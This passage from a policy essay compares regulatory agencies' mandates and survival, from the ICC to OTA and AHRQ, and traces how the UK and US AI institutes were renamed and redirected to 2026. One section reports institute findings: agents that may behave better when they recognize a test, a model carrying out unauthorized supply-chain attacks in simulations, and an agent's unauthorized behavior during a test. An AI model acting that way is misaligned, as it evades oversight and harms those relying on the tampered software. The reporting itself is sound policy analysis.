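The ICC now had the rival constituencies that are supposed to prevent capture, and they did keep it from simply favoring the railroads. In 1961, for instance, the Southern Railway bought larger, lighter grain cars and tried to cut its rates by about 60%. Barge operators and others objected, and the railroad got its full reduction only after about four years of hearings and lawsuits. Grain buyers paid more in the meantime. Rival industries help the public only if at least one of them wants what the public wants, and each of these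 wanted protection from the others.

Deregulation began partly inside the commission. In the late 1970s, President Carter's appointees made it easier for new trucking companies to get licenses, over the objections of the truckers' association and the Teamsters union. Congress went further in 1980 with separate laws for trucking and railroads. The number of licensed trucking companies more than doubled within a decade, and inflation-adjusted rail rates fell substantially. The industries evidently did not fully control the ICC, since a president could weaken their influence by choosing different commissioners. By 1995 the commission had little left to do, and that December Congress abolished it and gave most of its remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board.

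On this record, widening the ICC's mandate spread protection to more industries and did not cure capture. Whether it made capture worse is less clear, because a separate trucking agency might have protected truckers too. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated only air transport and admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978. Carpenter and Moss think it may be the closest American case to proven capture, although they consider the evidence of the airlines' intent and actions incomplete. The narrow agency and the broad one both restricted competition, probably because Congress had given them the power to decide who could enter the industries they regulated.

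Huntington's remedy was to move the ICC's regulatory work into the Commerce Department, under the policy guidance of its secretary. He defended this proposal in *The ICC Re-Examined* in 1953 against critics who wanted the commission to stay independent. The move might have weakened the railroads' influence, but only by strengthening political control. That same year, a dispute over car batteries showed how a Commerce Secretary could use such control.

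### The battery-additive affair

The National Bureau of Standards, which Congress renamed NIST in 1988, was part of the Commerce Department and had no regulatory power. It tested products for agencies that did, mainly the Federal Trade Commission, which pursued misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which pursued mail fraud. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, puts the cost of this work in 1952 at about $25,000, or 0.05% of the Bureau's budget.

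Since 1919 the Bureau had been testing additives that supposedly revived worn-out batteries and had never found one that helped. In 1948 Jess Ritchie, who sold an additive called AD-X2 in Oakland, California, began asking it to make an exception for his product. The Bureau found that AD-X2 was essentially a mixture of two common salts and had no useful effect. It normally avoided naming brands in public, but in 1950 it let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against false advertising, publish this result. Ritchie got his distributors to write to Congress, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau in the second half of 1951.

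In 1952 its new director, Allen Astin, hoped to end the dispute with a test based on Ritchie's procedure. Half of the batteries, chosen at random, received AD-X2, and only Astin knew which ones. Experts, including some on Ritchie's side, examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result, arguing that the Bureau had changed the agreed rule for replacing acid with water.

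That December, the staff of a Senate committee on small business publicized experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as proof that AD-X2 worked. MIT had not drawn that conclusion. Its researchers had used very weak acid, like that in a nearly flat battery. The Bureau could confirm only one of their eight findings, that treated cells produced smaller bubbles while charging.

Sinclair Weeks, who became Commerce Secretary in January 1953, saw Ritchie as a small businessman struggling against the government. In late February the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders as fraudulent, but it stopped three days later, after requests from Weeks and the committee's chairman. In March the Commerce Department forbade the Bureau to distribute information on battery additives and demanded Astin's resignation. Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau's staff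 were not objective enough "because they discount entirely the play of the market place".

As many as 400 employees threatened to leave, and the Bureau's head of weapons research warned that losing staff would set back the country's missile program. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president refused to arrange a review unless Astin stayed temporarily. Weeks agreed to this on April 17, a day before the resignation was due to take effect, and reinstated Astin permanently in August. The academy's reviewers called the tests excellent and agreed that AD-X2 was "without merit", as Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported.

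Ritchie acted deliberately and for a while changed policy in his favor, as someone capturing an agency would. But he did not represent the battery industry. Most battery manufacturers opposed additives, and Ritchie's supporters suggested that the Bureau was too close to them. The random assignment and the outside review are good evidence that the Bureau agreed with the manufacturers because they were right. Other agencies could also supply the Bureau with AD-X2 whether or not Ritchie cooperated, whereas today's AI institutes usually need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

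The Bureau was drawn into politics even though it had no regulatory powers. Weeks pointed out that its findings could lead other agencies to stop a company's advertising or its mail, which might be as damaging to a small company as a ban. The Bureau was protected by its importance to people who cared nothing about battery additives, including physicists and the armed forces. This fits Carpenter's view that an agency gains independence from a good reputation with several different groups. If the Bureau had tested only batteries, Astin would probably have had far fewer defenders.

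A 2025 history in Physics Today describes Astin's return as a crucial victory for American scientists. Ritchie also benefited. The Post Office canceled its fraud order in August 1953, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint about his advertising in 1956, after an examiner decided that satisfied customers counterbalanced the scientific evidence. A second review committee, which Weeks had asked to study the whole Bureau, recommended that it do more basic research and transfer its weapons work to the military, and 2,000 employees moved with that work. The committee also recommended that the Commerce Secretary share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products. The Bureau eventually stopped that testing altogether, which was easy because it had been such a small part of the work.

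## Whether broad or narrow agencies last longer

The simplest reason to expect agencies with broad mandates to last longer is that they can lose some of their tasks and carry on with the rest, as the National Bureau of Standards did. They also tend to have more groups willing to defend them, but they can make more enemies. A narrow agency may become indispensable to the people who rely on its only service, or it may finish its job and have no reason to continue. Few researchers have directly compared the lifespans of broad and narrow agencies, but several have studied how often agencies end, what puts them at risk, and what follows when their missions change.

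### How often agencies end

For his book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman identified 175 organizations that existed within US executive departments in 1923 and checked how many remained in 1973. Only 27, about 15%, had disappeared, which suggested that agencies were very durable.

Kaufman's method missed many short-lived agencies. An agency created in 1930 and abolished in 1950, for example, would not have existed in either of the years he examined. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) note in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Kaufman admitted this bias toward continuity. They followed 63 federal bodies created during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term (1933 to 1936). More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007.

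*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) used a larger sample that avoided Kaufman's problem. It included 426 agencies created after 1945 and listed in the *United States Government Manual*, but left out advisory, educational and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended. That is about 3.8% a year, compared with 0.3% in Kaufman's sample.

Part of the difference comes from the definition of an ending. Lewis counts an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all change, even if its staff continue much of the work elsewhere. In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. The National Biological Service also closed, but most of its staff and functions moved to the Geological Survey. Lewis counts each as one ending, along with each of the four narcotics agencies that the government closed when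 it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, even though that change gave supporters of drug enforcement a stronger agency.

### Political opponents and protective design

Lewis explains these endings mainly by politics. People who opposed an agency's creation usually keep opposing it, and an election can give them the power to end it. Lewis estimated that a surviving agency's chance of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the one in office when the agency began. The chance was also about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Under divided government, an agency's defenders are more likely to control at least one of them.

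Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of termination peaks about five years after it starts. They also found that agencies were less likely to end when the government was running a large deficit, which is odd if politicians close agencies mainly to save money.

Legislators who expect to lose power can try to protect an agency in advance. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) examined five ways Congress limits a president's influence. Congress can create the agency by statute, exclude it from presidential reorganization plans, keep its budget request out of the usual White House review, give its leaders fixed terms, or limit how many of them may come from one party. Agencies with such protections lasted significantly longer.

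Some of these protections make an agency harder to abolish, and Lewis argues that they also make Congress less inclined to abolish it. A president can push an ordinary agency toward policies that Congress dislikes, and one president's views may differ sharply from the last one's. The views of the middle member of Congress change much more slowly, so an agency that presidents can't easily influence will usually stay closer to what Congress wants. This part of the argument is hard to test. Lewis had no measure of policy that covered hundreds of agencies, so he had to assume that agencies insulated from presidents were closer to Congress's preferences.

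A design meant to protect an agency may also work differently as the agency ages. In the New Deal study, Boin and colleagues found that independence from existing departments made a new agency more likely to end during its first five or six years and less likely afterward. Having a board or commission instead of a single head had a similar effect. The timing of these shifts is doubtful because the researchers fitted a 20-term model to only 47 endings. The early risk is plausible, though, because a young agency outside any department has no powerful secretary to defend it.

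### What happens when an agency changes its mission

None of these findings is about breadth. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) came closer in *Does organizational adaptation really matter*, which studied agencies that added purposes to their missions or dropped existing ones. They tested two theories with opposite predictions. Many scholars of public administration believe agencies have to adapt to keep the support of politicians and the public. Organizational ecologists, who study populations of organizations somewhat as biologists study species, think change is dangerous because it is expensive, managers often misjudge what change is needed, and outsiders prefer organizations that behave predictably.

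The study covered 142 US agencies from 1933 to 2011, all of which the *Government Manual* had listed as independent for at least a year. By the end of 2011, 74 had ended, a rate of about 1.5% a year. Agencies supply their own entries for the manual, including a statement of purpose. The researchers compared each year's statement with the previous one and counted the purposes added or dropped. Forty-two agencies never changed their stated mission, and 13 changed it at least 20 times.

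Boin and colleagues analyzed these records with Cox models, which compare each agency that ends with all the agencies that had survived to the same age. If agencies with a certain feature end more often than expected from this comparison, the feature has a hazard ratio above 1. A ratio of 2 means twice the yearly risk of ending of an otherwise similar agency, and a ratio of 0.5 means half.

The study does not establish whether broader missions help agencies last longer. In its final model, each added purpose had a hazard ratio of 0.43 and each removed purpose a ratio of 1.19. These estimates associate broadening with longer survival and narrowing with shorter survival, but neither was statistically significant. The standard errors are large enough that an added purpose might reduce the risk of an agency ending by 90% or nearly double it.

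Timing seemed to matter more. The researchers recorded whether an agency had changed its stated mission before, after or in the same year as a new law that affected it. They used one model with a one-year gap and another with a two-year gap.

| When the agency changed its stated mission | Model | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One year before a new law | One-year | 7.43 |
| Two years before a new law | Two-year | 4.06 |
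| In the same year as a new law | Two-year | 8.75 |
| One year after a new law | One-year | 0.23 (not clearly different from 1) |
| Two years after a new law | Two-year | 0.12 |

The researchers concluded that an agency's best strategy for survival is to wait for legislators to act and then adjust. If they are right, mission creep endangers the agency itself, while delegated expansion is fairly safe. These terms fit the researchers' conclusion only approximately, because an agency can also restate its purposes without exceeding its mandate.

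The evidence for this advice is weaker than the ratios suggest. Agencies changed their missions a year before a new law in only about 50 of the 4,885 agency-years in the data. The study's summary statistics imply that about five agencies ended in those years, and about one in the years classed as two years after a law. In the raw data, a change two years after a law is uncorrelated with an agency's ending. Such a change appears to protect agencies only when the model adjusts for the other categories, which overlap because some agencies had several laws passed about them in a short time.

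Another problem is that a change counts as early only if a law followed it. This excludes agencies that quietly took on new work and never provoked Congress, though they might be the most successful examples of mission creep. Some of the laws that did follow may have been hostile, and some of the agencies may have changed their missions because they were already in trouble. The results therefore can't show that taking the initiative put these agencies in danger.

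Mission statements are an imperfect measure too, because an agency's priorities can shift without a change in its statement, as when tax investigators preferred drug money and identity theft cases to the tax gap. Finally, the researchers excluded units inside departments, such as NIST and the FDA, partly because the manual has little consistent information on them. The researchers expected such units to end more often than independent agencies do.

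### Money and legal origin

The study's results on budgets and legal origin are based on more data. Agencies with budgets in the smallest quarter had a hazard ratio of 3.15. For legal origin, the study uses a four-level scale: an act of Congress, a reorganization plan, an executive order, and a departmental or military order. Each step down the scale multiplied the hazard by 1.56.

Suppose a large agency created by statute has a 1% chance of ending each year. An agency created by departmental order is three steps lower, and each step multiplies the risk by 1.56, so its chance is about 3.8%. If it is also small, its risk is another 3.15 times higher, or about 12% a year. If these annual risks stay constant, the large statutory agency has about a 10% chance of ending within ten years, and the small agency created by departmental order has about a 72% chance.

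| Agency | Chance of ending each year | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Large, created by statute | 1% | 90% |
| Large, created by executive order | 2.4% | 78% |
| Small, created by statute | 3.2% | 73% |
| Small, created by executive order | 7.7% | 45% |
| Small, created by departmental order | 12% | 28% |

The example assumes that the two effects multiply, as they do in the model, and that the risk stays the same every year. Real agencies face more risk when they are young. A small budget may also be a sign of weak political support rather than the reason an agency ends.

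If size protects agencies, breadth might help indirectly, since broad agencies usually have larger budgets. But Lewis found that budget size made little difference. The two studies also disagree about agencies facing a president from the opposing party. Lewis found that these agencies had a higher hazard of termination, whereas Boin and colleagues found in an additional check that they had less than half the usual hazard. The periods studied may explain the difference. The sample of independent agencies includes many from the New Deal and the Second World War, and Democrats closed many of the agencies their own party had created. Of the New Deal bodies that ended, 83% did so under a Democratic president and Congress.

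In both studies, agencies with a basis in statute lasted longer, although the effect was not clear in the smaller New Deal study. This may partly reflect selection, because Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that already has broad support.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

A statute protects an agency much better from a president than from Congress. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise it on the effects of new technology. Members complained that they had to rely on experts from the executive branch, who were often promoting the programs Congress was trying to judge. Representative Chuck Mosher said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

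The office covered subjects as varied as energy, health care, defense and the environment, but its only work was to study technologies and report on them, usually setting out options without recommending one. The law did not allow it to run laboratories. A study could begin only at the request of a committee chair or the office's governing board, or on the director's initiative after consulting the board. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) counts about 750 publications over the office's lifetime, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

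By Lewis's measures, the OTA was well protected. It was established by statute, belonged to the legislative branch, and had a director whose term could last six years. Its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, with members from both chambers. These features protected the office from interference by presidents, but the threat came from Congress.

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising a smaller government. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was under threat, the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of the OTA's duties. Critics had complained for years that the OTA's studies took too long to be useful in legislative debates, duplicated other work or showed bias. Some Republicans still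 resented its skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program.

The office's last full budget was $21.3 million. Congress provided another $3.6 million to shut it down, and it closed on September 29, 1995, according to Princeton University, which hosts an archive of the office's work.

Covering many subjects did not save the OTA and may have made it easier to close. Many committees used its reports occasionally, but none depended on them constantly. No industry needed its approval, and no large group of citizens received a service from it. The National Bureau of Standards also covered many subjects, but physicists and the armed forces relied on its work every day. Breadth probably helps an agency survive only if it brings in supporters who would be hurt by the agency's closure.

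Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so in a sense the OTA has existed in law for more than thirty years without staff or a budget. Congress could reopen it by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final spending law included no money for it. A law for the American AI center would likewise protect it more from a president than from the legislators who control its budget.

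Some of the OTA's work later resumed at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Starting in 2002, Congress directed the GAO to develop technology assessment, and the GAO had produced 16 assessments by 2019. That year it created a new office for science and technology and planned to increase the number of analysts from 49 to 140. But the OTA's staff had dispersed long before, and Congress had to pay to build up the expertise again.

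### The agency that stopped writing guidelines

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) came under attack from the same Congress and survived. Congress had created it in 1989 to study which medical treatments work. It gave grants to researchers and convened expert panels to write guidelines for doctors. Many operations were far more common in some parts of the country than in others, and supporters hoped better evidence would reduce unnecessary treatment and save money.

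A guideline that advises against an operation can cost surgeons and manufacturers a lot of money. Researchers funded by the agency had found no good evidence that spinal fusion, which joins bones in the back, helped most patients who had it. In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on acute lower back pain. Its panel concluded that most patients recover within about a month and that surgery helps only a few.

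Some back surgeons were furious. The North American Spine Society criticized the research, and a surgeon founded a group that lobbied Congress to abolish the agency. A company that made screws for spinal fusion sued unsuccessfully to stop the guideline. The timing helped the agency's opponents, because the new majority was looking for programs to cut and associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health care plan. Opponents in the House tried to end the agency's funding. The agency survived, but Congress cut its 1996 budget by more than a fifth.

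The agency stopped writing guidelines in 1996, after publishing 19. It began paying universities and other research centers to review the evidence on particular treatments, and left medical societies and insurers to turn those reviews into advice. In December 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), removing "policy" from its name. The new law emphasized the quality and safety of care. By 2001 the agency's budget was about twice its 1996 budget.

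This narrowed the agency's functions in practice, and its leaders accepted it under political pressure. They could give something up because the agency had several functions, whereas the OTA would have had no purpose without its reports. The health agency also had allies among university researchers who received its grants. Two cases can't establish that a wider set of functions prolongs an agency's life, particularly since the OTA was part of Congress and closing it let members show that they were cutting their own spending. But they suggest that the number of functions may matter more for survival than the number of subjects.

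### What survival is worth

A study of agency survival would count the health agency as a success and the OTA as a failure, but whether the public should agree depends on what happened to their work. The health agency kept its researchers, its grants and its ability to review evidence. If its leaders had insisted on continuing to write guidelines, Congress might have ended all of this, and the guidelines would have stopped anyway. On this reasoning, giving up one function was a sensible way to protect the others.

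The harm from the agency's retreat is harder to measure. An evidence review gives doctors information but no recommendation, and a medical society that writes the guideline may have members who earn their living from the treatment. The number of spinal fusions in the United States rose by about three-quarters between 1996 and 2001. The retreat may have contributed, but new implants came onto the market in 1996 and probably account for much of the increase. Officials at other agencies may also have avoided similar subjects, because they could see that a small, organized profession had nearly ended an agency over an unwelcome finding.

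Some researchers would not say that the renamed agency simply survived. *Organizational Demography*, a reference entry on how public organizations begin, change and end, describes a view in which even a new name can mark the end of an agency's previous form. Its example is the Dutch air traffic agency, which took a new name in 1998 as its work became more international. Some names change for trivial reasons, so the view would go too far if it counted every new name as an ending. It is more convincing for AHCPR, which had given up its most contested function before it took the new name.

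Survival is most valuable when an agency keeps people and knowledge that would be hard to replace, or when it might later recover what it lost. AHRQ stopped issuing voluntary guidelines, but it still supports the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts that recommends screening tests and other preventive care. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave the panel's strongest recommendations legal force by requiring most private insurers to cover those services.

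An agency's survival can also do harm if it hides the loss of some of the agency's work. When the OTA closed, everyone in Congress knew it was gone, and some members began trying to restore it or build a substitute. But if an agency keeps its name and budget while dropping its most controversial work, outsiders may assume someone is still doing that work. Legislators then have less reason to assign it to another body.

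The retreat of 1996 did not permanently protect the health agency. On March 27, 2025, the health department announced that it would merge AHRQ with the office that advises the health secretary on policy to form an Office of Strategy. Many of the agency's employees received dismissal notices within days. This time the pressure came from the executive branch, not Congress, and AHRQ's statute did not prevent the cuts. In June 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that the health secretary could dismiss members of the preventive services panel and block its recommendations before they took effect. In July, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. postponed the panel's meeting.

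## How the British and American AI institutes have been redirected

The American health research agency lost many of its staff to an executive decision even though it had a statute. The British and American AI institutes have no statute of their own, and people above them have redirected both several times since 2023.

Both institutes began in early November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned a temporary task force into Britain's AI Safety Institute. The US Commerce Department announced an institute of the same name, housed in NIST, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. ABC News reports that leading American companies agreed to share details of their models with the US institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines.

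### Britain's renaming in February 2025

On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He needed nobody's permission because the institute was part of his department. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) notes that the announcement followed some controversy over whether the government was losing interest in AI safety. Britain and the United States had just declined to sign an international agreement on AI.

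Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which the department was dealing with through other programs. It would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also gave the institute more to do. A new criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, and the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

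The UK government presented all this as continuity. Its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it had focused on security from the start. That was mostly true, but its 2023 plan had also listed biased output and discrimination among the effects on society that its staff would test for. Removing them formally narrowed the range of harms it covered, though probably only slightly, since most of the test results it had published by then were about other things.

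AI Now, a research institute that is often critical of technology companies, objected to the new partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory. It saw the partnership as a turn toward using advanced AI in defense, where it thinks the models' security flaws are dangerous. Kyle's letter describes the two groups of scientists as assessing what the models can do, so the criticism was about where the partnership might lead. Helping a ministry adopt the models would be a different job from testing them. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services. Another government unit had negotiated it, and the institute was not given the job of promoting AI.

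### What the British institute went on studying

A more serious worry was that the institute would take "security" to mean only the misuse of AI by criminals and hostile states, and would stop studying systems that escape human control without anyone misusing them. Kyle kept this subject in his letter, warning that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

The institute's later work is consistent with the letter. The House of Lords heard in January 2026 that the institute was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control, according to Westminster Brief, a site that records parliamentary debates. By February, funding for the institute's Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems behave as intended, had reached £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Blog* (2026). In April, the institute published a post on what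 AI agents can learn about the environments in which researchers test them, which matters because an agent that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that others rely on. The model did this more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute also published an incident report about an agent's unauthorized behavior during one of its own cybersecurity tests. On October 1, it described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

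These studies examine AI systems doing things that nobody asked them to do, and an institute that had dropped the subject would have had no reason to publish them. Its blog is still a selective record, particularly because it does some of its work in secret. The AI Security Institute also continued some work on dangerous knowledge. In December 2025 it reported that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work.

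### A new department, new tasks and more money

On July 22, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the institute's parent department, divided its work among other departments, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The move left the institute's mandate unchanged but placed it alongside teams with different jobs. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector, and a new AI Taskforce at the center of government had growth and prosperity among its aims.

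The Institute for Government, which studies how Britain is run, warned that moving responsibilities around would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords quoted in Computer Weekly, thought such a change would take 12 months, or about three generations of advanced models. He asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum. The reports it published that autumn suggest that it mostly did.

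Its leadership changed too. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director early in the year, and by November there were two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the chief technology officer, would step back at the end of September for personal reasons. Leung remained vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce. Leung had also been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a job that included setting up "AI Growth Zones", and so had been helping to attract AI investment while leading the technical side of a body that tests AI companies' products.

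The biggest interruption to the institute's work in 2026 came from Washington. For 17 days, developers held back new models at the White House's request, and the institute could not carry out part of its remit. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Burnham faced a question about it in Parliament. A foreign government had briefly narrowed what the institute could do, although its remit was unchanged.

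By October 12 the institute was evaluating the newest models again, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers also gave it the new task of examining, with the National Cyber Security Centre, how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Narayan said the same day that the institute would play a significant role in shaping technical standards. Planning for emergencies and shaping standards both go beyond testing and research, so this was delegated expansion of its functions.

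Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million for the institute in the October budget, without saying how many years it would cover. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget from £66 million to £106 million. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in November that the institute's work still depended on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talented people.

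### The letter to the Prime Minister

On November 29, 2026, the two directors wrote to Burnham, who read parts of their letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes the transcript. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They stressed that they were very unsure, but thought AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the directors found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

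Burnham went a little further than the directors. He read out a passage that called the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement highly uncertain, then told the committee that such AI appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes those words to the letter, but the transcript shows that they were Burnham's own.

The letter is good evidence that the renaming did not stop the institute from working on loss of control. It is weaker evidence of the institute's independence, because a prime minister has good reason to publish a warning that supports his plans. Burnham had already promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he used the letter to introduce four principles for an international agreement. A harder test would be whether the government published a finding that embarrassed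 it, such as a serious flaw in a model it was using in public services.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The American institute survived, but it lost the order that had assigned many of its tasks. In March *Wired* reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's research partners. The new version left out AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and called for reducing "ideological bias".

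In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Like Kyle, he did it by announcement. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear how the institute had limited anyone, since it had only ever issued voluntary guidance.

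Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told the center to compare American systems with those of foreign rivals, to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in the rivals' models, and to resist foreign regulation of American companies. The center lost some subjects and gained new functions. This was a much larger change than the British one, because the center now had to promote the interests of the companies whose models it tested.

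The center's early work under its new name shows how the two roles can overlap. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than leading American ones. That result was convenient for American companies, but it may also have been right, and outsiders could read the report and dispute its methods.

### More testing and fewer reports

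The center's work grew again in 2026. In February it began an initiative to develop standards for AI agents, including standards for security and identity (Almeida, 2026, *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*). It also signed new testing agreements with developers. By October it had a part in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This was delegated expansion too, and companies' participation remained formally voluntary.

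The American center's budget did not keep up with its tasks. ABC News puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. IFP, a think tank in Washington, puts it at $15 million and estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year for the tasks related to AI readiness in the administration's AI Action Plan, close to what Britain was spending on its institute before the October increase.

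The center also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. Someone who runs all of NIST can't give a small center much attention, and such short appointments make it hard to plan research or reassure staff.

Around the same time, the center stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why, and in November ABC News found that publication had not resumed. The reason is not public. Officials may have wanted to avoid embarrassing companies, or companies may have insisted on secrecy before they would share unreleased models. The center may also have had too few staff to write and approve the reports.

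Whatever the cause, the halt makes the center less useful to everyone outside the government. Hospitals and banks can't account for a weakness they haven't heard about, and other researchers can't check whether the tests were any good. Outside scientists reviewed and vindicated the National Bureau of Standards' tests in the battery-additive dispute of 1953, but outsiders can't do the same for an unpublished evaluation of an AI model.

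### Closer ties to the White House

The center took its present name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026. A change in its reporting line during the same months was more important than the new name, which did not by itself change the center's tasks or powers.

Reuters, citing a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a desire to have the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

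In November ABC News carried an Associated Press story that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story cited two former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The two accounts support each other, but both rely on anonymous officials, and neither shows how much control the White House has over individual findings.

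According to the Associated Press, critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could politicize decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the center might change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. The AP also reports that others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both could turn out to be right, since an office can gain influence and lose independence at the same time. The British case shows that an institute can move closer to the head of government without being silenced. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July, received more money in October and had its warning published in November. But Burnham announced that move openly and the institute kept publishing, whereas the American arrangement is informal and came after the reports had stopped. Outsiders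 would be unlikely to notice if the White House asked the center to soften a finding. There is also no sign yet of the extra money. The critics therefore have the stronger case for now, although nobody has produced an example of an altered finding.

### Whether "narrowing" is the right word

The table lists the main changes. None of them gave either institute the power to compel a company to do anything.

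| Change | Who made it, and how | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025: new name and priorities | Technology secretary, by announcement and letter | Harms: bias and free speech removed, more work on crime added |
| UK, July 2026: move to the Cabinet Office | Prime minister, by reorganization | Reporting line |
| UK, September 2026: delayed access to models | White House, by a request to developers | Testing, for 17 days |
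| UK, October 2026: incident planning, standards, £120 million | Ministers, by announcement and budget | Functions and money added |
| US, June 2025: CAISI | Commerce secretary, by announcement | Harms: greater focus on national security. Functions: promotion added |
| US, 2026: larger role in testing before release | Administration, by policy and voluntary agreements | Functions added |
| US, by August 2026: no more public reports | Not known | Publication lost in practice |
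| US, autumn 2026: CAISSI | Administration, by renaming | Name |
| US, autumn 2026: reporting to the White House | White House, informally | Reporting line |

Most changes to the British institute's mandate have been delegated expansion rather than narrowing. Ministers removed two subjects in 2025, but they added others and have since given the institute more functions and more money. The decision on bias was a narrowing, and it may matter more now than it did at the time. Kyle justified it by pointing to other work in his department. That department no longer exists, and the Cabinet Office fact sheet on the reorganization lists new homes for AI strategy and online safety but does not mention work on bias.

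The American history is more mixed. On paper the center has more functions than it had in 2023, because it now promotes American AI as well as testing it. But it covers fewer harms to the public and no longer publishes reports on its tests, so its mandate has become much narrower for people outside the government who relied on its findings.

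## Which lessons carry over to AI institutes

The AI institutes are only three years old, so people who want to redesign them borrow from older agencies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, does this openly. It would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, and put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does with big banks and nuclear plants. Such borrowing makes sense only if the institutes are similar enough to the older agencies.

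### The argument and its premises

The argument that an AI institute should keep a narrow mandate has three premises:

- An AI institute resembles the older agencies in the ways that affected their work.
- Broad mandates caused the bad results at those agencies, such as neglected tasks and lost expertise.
- The same causes are at work in the institutes now.

The claim that broad mandates made agencies perform badly is the weakest, because the agencies that did badly usually had other problems too, such as lax capital rules at the FSA and underfunding of the FDA's food program.

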